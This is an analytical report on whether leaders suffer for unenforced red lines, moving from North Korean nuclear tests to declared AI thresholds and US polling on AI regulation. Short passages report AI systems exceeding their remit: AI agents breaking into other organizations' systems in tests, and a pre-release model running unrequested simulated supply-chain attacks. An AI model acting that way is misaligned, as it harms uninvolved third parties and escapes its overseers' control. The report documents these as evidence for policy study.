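Pew used to ask Americans how closely they had followed particular news stories. The first two rows below come from Pew Research Center (2012), the third from Pew Research Center (2013) and the last from its *April 4-7, 2013, Omnibus Final Topline* (2013).

| Interviews | Story | Very closely | Not at all closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May–1 June 2009 | Reports of North Korean nuclear and missile tests | 34% | 13% |
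| 2–5 December 2010 | Tensions between North and South Korea | 35% | 16% |
| 14–17 February 2013 | North Korean nuclear test | 18% | 37% |
| 4–7 April 2013 | North Korean military threats and plan to restart a reactor | 36% | 20% |

Eighteen percent of Americans followed the third nuclear test very closely, about half the share that had followed the second as closely, which is what habituation predicts. The same share very closely followed Pope Benedict's decision to resign that week. Americans were still concerned about North Korean nuclear weapons, which Gallup (2013) found 83 percent considered a critical threat just before the test. The test may have told them little they did not already believe.

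Seven weeks later, when North Korea was threatening the United States directly, the share of Americans paying close attention had doubled. The story became the most closely followed foreign news of the year so far, according to Pew Research Center (2013). Interest in the test had faded, but interest in North Korea generally had not. YouGov's *Americans Continue To See North Korea As An Enemy* (2013) found that as many people thought the threats were a political stunt as thought they were serious.

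Two nuclear tests are too few to establish a trend, and the questions differed, since the 2009 one also covered missiles. But the claim that Americans never paid attention is wrong, because 70 percent followed the 2009 story at least fairly closely.

### Why did concern jump in 2017?

Pew Research Center's *Increasing Public Concern Over North Korea's Nuclear Capability, Intentions* (2017) shows that Americans were much more worried about North Korea in 2017 than in 2013, although it had tested three more nuclear devices in between. If repetition alone dulled the public's reaction, they should have been less worried.

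| View | April 2013 | October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The United States should take North Korea's nuclear threats very seriously | 56% | 71% |
| North Korea's leaders are really willing to use nuclear weapons against the United States | 47% | 65% |
| North Korea can reach the United States with a nuclear missile | 47% | 64% |

Simple habituation does not explain how Americans reacted to North Korean tests. Two possible reasons are that North Korea had shown it could do something new and that political leaders and journalists were warning of the danger.

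WAMC's *Growing Number Of Americans Say North Korea Is A Top Threat* (2017) reported that the figure in the Chicago Council's survey rose from 60 to 75 percent in a year. The Council interviewed people between 27 June and 19 July, so North Korea's first intercontinental missile test, on 4 July, took place during the interviews. Trump's "fire and fury" threat and the sixth nuclear test came weeks later and cannot have caused the rise.

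This favours new capability as the explanation, but not decisively, because other events may account for some of the 15 points. Trump had been tweeting about North Korean missiles since January, and Otto Warmbier, an American student whom North Korea had jailed and then sent home in a coma, died that June.

Pew's results by party support the same conclusion. The belief that North Korea could reach the United States rose from 49 to 63 percent among Republicans and from 46 to 64 percent among Democrats. If dislike of Trump had caused the alarm, the belief would not have risen so much among Republicans. The belief that North Korea's leaders were willing to attack rose by 10 points among Republicans but by 27 among Democrats, who had been calmer than Republicans while Obama was president. Some of the increase among Democrats probably reflects worry about Trump, whom 84 percent of Americans thought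 really willing to use force against the North.

Other threats were also receding. The Islamic State group was losing its territory in 2017, which left more room for public concern about North Korea. Fox News found that the share of voters who considered rogue nations such as North Korea and Iran the biggest danger to national security rose from 12 to 33 percent during that year, while the share choosing terrorist groups fell from 51 to 27 percent.

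Concern then dropped quickly even though North Korea kept its missiles. Between 2017 and 2019 the share calling its programme a major threat fell by 22 points in Pew's polls, and the Chicago Council's figure was back to 59 percent by 2018. The number and range of the weapons cannot explain this drop, so people seem to have been responding to the shock of a new capability, the open confrontation between Trump and Kim Jong Un, or both. The two ended together in 2018, when North Korea suspended its long-range tests and Trump began meeting Kim, so polls cannot show which mattered more.

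### The missile tests that raised no alarm

North Korea resumed intercontinental missile tests in 2022, the closest parallel to 2017, but Americans reacted differently. Between February 2022 and February 2023, the share of Gallup respondents who named North Korea as the greatest enemy of the United States went from 6 to 7 percent, a negligible change. The share who called its weapons a critical threat fell from 78 to 73 percent, which may be chance.

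Habituation to long-range missiles would produce this contrast, but so would distraction. Russia invaded Ukraine in the same months, and Americans were already preoccupied with China. In Gallup's 2023 poll, 50 percent named China as the greatest enemy and 32 percent named Russia. A Pew survey that year showed a similar pattern, with 50 percent for China, 17 percent for Russia and 2 percent for North Korea (The Diplomat 2025). Joe Biden's government also made no "fire and fury" threats in 2022. It offered talks and condemned the launches without starting a public quarrel with Kim.

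Distraction best explains the decline on the "greatest enemy" question, because people can give only one answer. Someone who switches from North Korea to China lowers the North's score without becoming less afraid of it. The decline is smaller on the other questions, where people can call every threat critical. Gallup's figure fell 9 points between 2018 and 2024. The Council's fell 10 points between March 2021 and 2025, falling 10 points among Republicans, 12 among Democrats and 8 among independents. Friedhoff attributes part of the fall to coverage of Gaza and Ukraine and to turmoil at home.

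AP-NORC's polls show hardly any trend in concern about North Korea's nuclear programme. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned was 52 percent in January 2019 and 51 percent in February 2026, and it stayed between 45 and 54 percent in the polls between. It tended to rise and fall with concern about Iran's nuclear programme, which AP-NORC asked about in all ten polls. The correlation between the two is about 0.75, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step. Concern about both countries rose by five or six points between February and March 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, and was high again in November 2023, a month after Hamas attacked Israel.

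The 2026 poll contains another hint that people do not have North Korea specifically in mind. Fifty-two percent were extremely or very concerned about Russia's nuclear programme, 51 percent about North Korea's, 49 percent about China's and 48 percent about Iran's. These figures are within the margin of error of one another, even though Russia has thousands of warheads and Iran had none. Many respondents are probably uneasy about hostile countries and nuclear weapons in general. If so, the question would barely detect the public getting used to one country's tests.

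### Had people given up, or did they feel safe?

There is some evidence that Americans became resigned to North Korea's nuclear programme. In 2019, 58 percent told Pew that North Korea's leaders were not serious about addressing concerns over the programme, up from 49 percent a year earlier. Fear of the programme was falling at the same time. People who had given up on a solution might well become both more pessimistic and less worried.

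The Chicago Council's 2025 survey makes widespread resignation less likely. Seventy-one percent supported using sanctions to isolate and pressure North Korea while it continued to build weapons, and about 75 percent were willing to see Trump meet Kim, some only if North Korea first made a concession. Support for establishing diplomatic relations despite the weapons was 44 percent in 2021, 46 percent in 2022 and 44 percent in 2025. If Americans were gradually accepting a nuclear North Korea, that figure should have risen.

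Friedhoff interprets the 76 percent who wanted to focus on other problems as preferring to ignore North Korea, perhaps because three decades of effort had achieved so little. But 71 percent of the same respondents favoured sanctions, so at least 47 percent must have supported both policies. People can want the government to spend its time elsewhere and still want it to keep up the pressure, and for many this is probably a judgement about priorities. Americans also still care about the general goal of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which eight in ten called a very important aim of foreign policy in 2026, according to Gallup figures in Semafor's *Americans see thwarting nuclear weapons as top US priority* (2026).

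The idea that Americans came to trust deterrence fits the 2017 polling poorly. Someone reassured by deterrence would accept that North Korea could strike the United States but doubt that it would, yet the belief that it could and the belief that it would became more common together. Opinion may have changed since then, and repeating Pew's two questions would be an inexpensive way to find out. AP-NORC's results show little sign of a change, since half the public still sees a direct threat worth serious concern. Some of those people may trust Kim not to attack on purpose but fear an accident or a miscalculation.

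### South Korean voters and investors

South Koreans have lived with the North's provocations for much longer than Americans have, and at closer range. After the third nuclear test, journalists remarked on how little they seemed to care. The Asan Institute (2013), a think tank in Seoul, acknowledged that the public had largely shrugged off both the test and the previous year's missile launches. Fewer than 5 percent of voters said North Korean issues had decided their vote in either of the 2012 national elections. But the institute interpreted opinion surveys as showing that people took these events seriously despite their muted reaction.

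Share prices are a more immediate measure. South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, closed about 2.4 percent lower on the day of the first nuclear test in October 2006. It fell by only 0.2 or 0.3 percent on the days of the second, third and fourth tests, although during the second, in 2009, it dropped much further before recovering by the close. It fell by about 1.2 percent after each of the last two tests, in September 2016 and September 2017.

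The first four figures resemble habituation, but the last two do not. These are raw changes, though. A proper event study subtracts the movement investors would have expected given how other markets moved, and a fall of around 1 percent is not unusual for the KOSPI. On the day of the fifth test, for instance, Samsung's shares were already falling because of a phone recall.

Investors are also a poor stand-in for voters. They judge whether a test will change future profits, and they can lose money if they are wrong. A fund manager can correctly conclude that a test will not lead to war, and buy shares, while still believing that the government has failed. Share prices therefore give some indication of expected danger but almost none of whether anyone blames a president.

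### What the weather can and cannot teach

Other fields have better data on how people respond to repeated events. *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change* (2019), by Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, uses more than two billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. It compares how often people in each county mentioned the weather with how unusual that week's temperature was for the county.

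People posted more about a temperature when it was unusual, but the effect wore off if the same conditions kept returning. Their idea of normal weather seemed to be based mainly on what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier. The emotional tone of the posts showed that extreme temperatures still made people unhappier even after they had stopped remarking on them.

Americans may similarly have come to talk less about the danger from North Korea while still disliking it. By 2024 only 4 percent named it as the United States' greatest enemy, but 73 percent still called its nuclear weapons a critical threat.

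The comparison with weather is limited. Everyone feels the weather directly, and Moore and colleagues had thousands of observations of much the same event. North Korea has carried out only six nuclear tests, each in different political circumstances, and Americans know of them only through the news. Twitter posts about the heat also don't show whom the writers hold responsible. If the window of two to eight years did apply to nuclear tests, a seventh might strike many Americans as new, because the last one, in September 2017, already lies outside that window.

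### Does the penalty itself shrink?

Americans could get used to North Korean tests without getting used to presidents who fail to act on their words. Voters might even resent each broken promise more than the last, as people do with someone who keeps letting them down.

Approval ratings cannot show whether Americans got used to North Korean nuclear tests. The visible drop in the president's approval was already close to zero after the first test, so later drops could not be much smaller. Because there had been no earlier nuclear tests to get used to, habituation could explain that first result only if Americans were already used to lesser breaches, such as missile launches and the expulsion of inspectors.

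An experiment could measure the effect directly by varying how many red lines the other country has already crossed without consequence, but none of the survey experiments described earlier does so. A suitable design would need at least four groups. Two would read that North Korea had never tested a nuclear device, and two that it had tested five, each after a president had called a test unacceptable. Within each pair, the current president would call a test unacceptable in one group and say nothing in the other, and North Korea would then test. The difference in approval within each pair is the audience cost for that history. If repetition reduces the penalty, the difference should be smaller after five earlier tests than after none.

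Such an experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group, or nearly 4,500 altogether, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the audience cost to half its size. It would have to be this large because the audience cost was only about a third of a standard deviation in the most recent American sample.

An experiment on habituation would also have to separate people who are used to the tests from people who excuse the president. Someone who learns that five earlier threats failed may forgive him because stopping the tests now looks impossible, rather than because they are used to them. Researchers could ask participants whether any president could have prevented the test, and vary whether the earlier unenforced statements came from the current president or his predecessors.

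Reading that something has happened five times is still different from living through it. An experiment closer to real experience would follow the same people for several weeks. Half would judge a president's response to each of a series of North Korean tests. The other half would judge only the response to the last test, after reading a short account of the earlier ones so that both groups knew the same facts. If the first group punished the final empty threat less, repeated exposure would be the most likely reason.

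## Which AI thresholds have been declared, and what happened when they were crossed?

An AI threshold is a stated level of AI capability or behaviour at which a government or company says it will act. No government seems to have publicly warned a rival state that it would act if the rival's AI reached one, which would be the closest parallel to US presidents' warnings to North Korea. Existing thresholds mostly apply to companies and were set by governments or the companies themselves. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development and OpenAI reached the top level of its own cyber risk scale, with little visible damage to either company.

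| Threshold | Who declared it | Who has to obey | Stated consequence | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous AI research | Three private authors | Rival states | Sabotage | No government seems to have adopted it |
| No major military action without a human | Trump and Xi Jinping | Both governments | None | Days old |
| An international set of AI red lines | A campaign, the Global Call | Governments and companies | For governments to agree | No agreement in sight |
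| 10²⁵ computing operations in training | European Union | Companies | Legal duties, with fines for ignoring them | Enforcement powers began in August |
| White House accord | Trump and six companies | The six companies | None in law | Two months old |
| Inadequate safeguards | Anthropic | Itself | A pause in development | Dropped in February |
| Critical cybersecurity level | OpenAI | Itself | Stronger safeguards | Reached in September |

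### Would one state stop another's AI?

The best-known proposal for a line between states comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), whose *Superintelligence Strategy* is about AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others with such AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, each has a reason to hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch nuclear weapons if the other could reply in kind.

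Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even neutralize their nuclear forces, so no promise of peaceful use would reassure them. They also argue that rivals could interfere, because leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to put underground, and most laboratories have lax security. A rival could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.

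Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of acting before the other side succeeds. Five months before the war of 2026, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The war makes that comparison less encouraging.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes "intelligence recursion" as a threshold, meaning that AI systems carry out AI research and development with no human involvement. AI that only assists human researchers would not count. The paper rejects "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) as too vague for a rival to know what to avoid.

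Critics doubt that this line is clear enough. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the red line in nuclear deterrence is clear, since it is a nuclear attack. The share of research that AI does on its own could rise month by month inside a company, with no event for a foreign government to detect. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are for months or years.

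They also say that deterrence can work without a precise line. US generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had no wish to attack the grid. North Korea wanted its weapons, and vague warnings didn't stop it.

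The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that a state loses about as much by stopping its programme as by continuing and being sabotaged. If the programme has any chance of succeeding, the state does better to continue, unless the attack would do further damage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is still useful, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. This is a good argument that MAIM could slow a determined state, but a weaker argument that it could stop one.

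*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly considers deterrence promising but argues that it could not plausibly halt progress permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes MAIM as both a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that the threat of sabotage will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that people should help bring about a world in which the United States and China advance slowly together under that threat. The prediction could be true without any government announcing a line, because states can sabotage each other in secret.

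### Has any government drawn such a line?

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as officials understand the danger.

The closest thing to an American warning has come from outside government. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines how AGI might affect competition between the United States and China. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official. He considers sabotaging a leading state's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also considers missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous option.

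TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented bombing Chinese data centers as Stokes's advice, although the passages it quotes describe bombing as a last resort. It also said the report suggests AGI is inevitable, but the report's summary takes no position on whether or when AGI will arrive.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that the ideas might reach official policy through people who move between think tanks and government, and complained that the mainstream US media had largely ignored the report. This was a strong reaction to a report by a few private authors. No president had made the threat, so none could lose support for failing to carry it out.

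The US government tries to hold back China's AI without naming a level of capability it will not accept. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that an American technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Because export controls apply whatever China's AI can do, they set no threshold that would require the president to carry out a threat if China crossed it.

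### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House on 24 September 2026. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, according to the L.A. Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expected little more than a hotline, whose value would depend on who staffed it and how seriously each government took it.

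A White House fact sheet announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It also said both leaders agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, but they did not rule out any level of AI for themselves. Days later, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

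They went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He named no consequence for breaking the agreement and did not say what counts as major. Neither government can easily check how the other's commanders use software. Since the rule applies equally to both countries, it is closer to a shared principle than a warning.

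An incident in spring 2026 shows how little such a rule might prevent. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to intercept the ship by force. The incident would not have broken the rule that Trump and Xi later agreed, because a human was involved.

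### Limits that governments set for companies

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, and over 50 organizations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on clear, strongly enforced limits that outsiders could verify.

With about five weeks left, there was no sign of such an agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Ferguson (2026) had already seen little sign of an arms control agreement on AI in June. On 19 November Trump told leaders of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). He also said AI had "some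 bad elements" that needed careful management. Because he objected to other countries having a say, a treaty with enforcement looks very unlikely while he is president.

The campaign set the end of 2026 as its target, and no government had promised to meet it. If the date passes without an agreement, the campaign will have failed to persuade governments, but none of them will have broken a promise.

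The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and require developers to fix, restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

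Crossing the EU's threshold is legal and the leading companies do it routinely, so it does not embarrass the Commission. Its credibility would be at stake if a company ignored the duties that come with crossing and the Commission did nothing. By late November the Commission had held its enforcement powers for less than four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them.

The United States introduced a similar threshold in October 2023, when Joe Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, as he had promised during his campaign.

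Trump's replacement took more than 16 months and is voluntary. On 21 May 2026 he abruptly dropped plans to sign an order on powerful models, and observers blamed his allies in Silicon Valley. In June he signed a version under which developers share advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI, some in MAGA world fret* (2026) reports that dozens of activists, mostly conservatives and including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had asked him in a letter to make government testing compulsory. Amy Kremer, a long-standing Trump supporter who organized the letter, said a ham sandwich faced more regulation than AI.

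That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Members of the House of Representatives proposed requiring an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a temporary halt to advanced AI development. In September Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and called efforts against AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance suspected a Trojan horse when companies asked the government to regulate them. Rahm Emanuel, a Democrat and former White House chief of staff, said Trump had "nodded off".

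Stocks slipped that Monday. The Korea Times attributed the drop to the prospect of slower AI development, which would reduce demand for chips and building materials. If that is right, investors were worried about restraint rather than the lack of limits.

Two weeks later Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It sets out how companies should supervise themselves but does not name a capability they must not build, so a company could comply in full and still release a very dangerous model.

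Trump says his administration has already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The Pentagon had tried to label the company's models a security risk, and one of its more advanced models had been temporarily banned. The government can evidently act against a company without first declaring a threshold, and a president who decides case by case can't be accused of abandoning one.

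### Promises that companies made to themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI publish scales of dangerous capabilities and say what they will do at each level. In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and released the model with stronger safeguards. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology and also released it with stronger safeguards. Both companies did what they had said they would do, but this was easy because they could still sell their products.

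A promise to stop is harder to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. A revision that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

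Anthropic changed its promise in advance. It had not announced reaching a point where the old policy required a pause, so nobody could point to a day on which it had broken the promise. US presidents never formally withdrew their statements on North Korea after the country's tests. Anthropic's approach was more candid, but it removed the commitment before anyone could see whether Anthropic would keep it.

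The change made more sense if pausing alone would only have let a competitor move ahead. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. He offered independent auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems on the same terms as its staff, and asked competitors to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within an hour, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams. Amodei's position is consistent with the February revision, since both treat a pause as reasonable only if competitors can't take advantage of it. But Anthropic could have kept the old pledge by itself, while an industry-wide slowdown depends on competitors.

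Customers did not visibly punish Anthropic for the revision. Citing one unnamed source, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that the company's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Most customers buy a model for what it can do, and few are likely to have read the policy. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic did hurt the company, but the administration rejected guardrails, so it was hardly punishing Anthropic for loosening its own.

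The most visible staff protest came more than six months after the revision. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation on 8 September and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Biddle reports that Evan Hubinger, a colleague, agreed with him and put the odds of AI exterminating humanity at over 10 percent. Coxon objected to the race among all the leading companies, so his departure is poor evidence of anger about the February change.

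OpenAI faced a harder test in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" cybersecurity level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The 2025 version of the framework requires safeguards during the development of such a model as well as at release. It also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection, an exception that resembles Anthropic's concern about competitors.

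On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

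OpenAI was the first to announce the crossing, before the release. It can reasonably claim to have kept its promise, because the framework calls for stronger safeguards at the Critical level and does not forbid a release. But OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it. Britain's AI Security Institute provided an outside check later in September, when it reported on a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber protections switched off. In a simulation, that version carried out a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) in 29.2 percent of runs, although nobody had asked it to attack those targets. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The result shows that much depends on the protections, but not whether they work.

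The restrictions and the August pause delayed OpenAI somewhat and probably lost it some sales, but they do not seem to have put investors off. At the end of September, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. That valuation was an asking price, and investors may have valued the company more highly because Astra was so capable.

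## Would voters punish a government that let an AI threshold pass?

Voters would probably not punish the government much unless crossing the threshold led to harm they could feel. Most Americans are uneasy about AI and want tighter rules, but few treated it as a deciding issue in the 2026 midterms, and crossing an AI threshold is harder to see than a nuclear test. The penalty could be larger for a government that failed to stop a company at home, because stopping one does not require a war. These are judgements by analogy, since the audience-cost experiments described earlier covered invasions and a chemical attack, and no government seems yet to have drawn a public line against a rival's AI and let it pass.

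### How AI compares with North Korea's tests

The North Korean record suggests several features that affect how much an unenforced statement hurts a leader with voters. The table compares these features for North Korea's tests, an AI threshold that a government declares against a rival state, and one that it sets for companies at home.

| Feature | North Korean nuclear tests | A rival state's AI | A domestic company's AI |
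|---|---|---|---|
| How clearly people can see a crossing | Seismometers record it the same day | Mostly through intelligence that the rival can deny | Through company statements and disputed test scores |
| Stated consequence | Usually none | None so far | Fines for ignoring duties in EU law; none in the White House accord |
| Who crosses | A foreign enemy | A foreign competitor | A company whose products many voters use |
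| Price of enforcement | Possible war | Retaliation, possibly war | Slower products, lost investment, a smaller lead over China |
| Public attention | Very high in 2017, modest otherwise | Unknown | Rising, but far behind living costs |
| Party division | Presidents of both parties had failed by 2017 | Unclear | Voters in both parties want rules; Democrats gained from opposing data centres in 2026 |
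| Harm that people feel | None | Probably none at first | Possible through jobs, hacking and electricity bills |
| How often crossings come | Six in 11 years | Unknown | Often, for some thresholds |

The cases differ most in visibility. When North Korea tests a bomb, foreign scientists detect the tremor within minutes, and North Korea usually announces the test the same day. AI capability rises gradually, and its measured level depends on who tests it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government promises to act once an AI system can finish half of a set of research tasks without help. The company's engineers give the system plenty of time and the best tools and report 55 percent, while outside testers with a simpler set-up get 35 percent. Both scores are defensible, so a president who would rather not act can cite the lower one. If voters can't tell whether the president broke the promise,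 they can't punish him or her for breaking it.

The consequences of enforcing an AI threshold depend on who crosses it. Bombing a data centre in China could start a war between nuclear powers, so by the inequality given earlier, the domestic penalty for backing down would have to be enormous for the threat to be believable. By contrast, a government can stop a domestic company with a court order or a ban.

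Enforcing a threshold at home also carries political risk, though. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, and about a quarter used them every day. If the government withdrew a popular model, its users would notice that day, but they might never see the danger that justified the ban.

The effect of frequent crossings is harder to assess. Companies already cross the EU's computing threshold routinely, and probably few voters have noticed. Frequent crossings give critics more chances to complain, but each one gets less news coverage. The polls on North Korea are only a limited guide, because public concern did not fall steadily from one test to the next.

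### What Americans say they want

The polls in the next table measure concern about AI and support for limits on it, not readiness to vote on the subject. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) report two polls of about 1,000 registered voters each. The others are from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an Associated Press story on an AP-NORC poll, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

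| Date | Pollster | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Fox News | Develop AI carefully, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 carefully, 2 in 10 rapidly |
| May 2026 | Fox News | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very |
| June 2026 | Pew Research Center | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% both equally |
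| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| October 2026 | AP-NORC | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
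| October 2026 | Navigator Research | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |

Support for limits crosses party lines. In Navigator Research's poll, 74 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of independents wanted more regulation. *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 65 percent of respondents and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

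These are large majorities, but the questions are easy to agree with. Few people would tell an interviewer that they oppose safety standards. The Quinnipiac question mentions one cost, slower development, but leaves out others that a president would certainly bring up, such as China's progress. When pollsters raise China, opinion can look less settled. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults in which most people wanted development to slow down, very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A president could therefore appeal to public opinion either way, citing the wish for caution to justify stopping a company or the wish to stay ahead to justify doing nothing.

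The polls also suggest that the public worries most about a different threshold than some experts do. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fully automated AI research, the threshold Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed, is dangerous partly because people could lose control of the systems it produces.

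### How many would vote on it?

AI's rank as a political issue varies widely with how pollsters ask about it. Pew Research Center had registered voters rate 16 issues one at a time (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). AP-NORC asked what Congress should make a high priority, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, on the firm's findings after the election.

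| Pollster | Question | Share for AI | Share for the leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Is this issue very important to your vote? | 44% | 84%, the economy |
| AP-NORC | Should this be a high priority for Congress? | About 40%, for new laws on AI | About 80%, lowering living costs |
| Navigator Research | Which five issues should the president and Congress focus on? | 21% | 61%, inflation and the cost of living |
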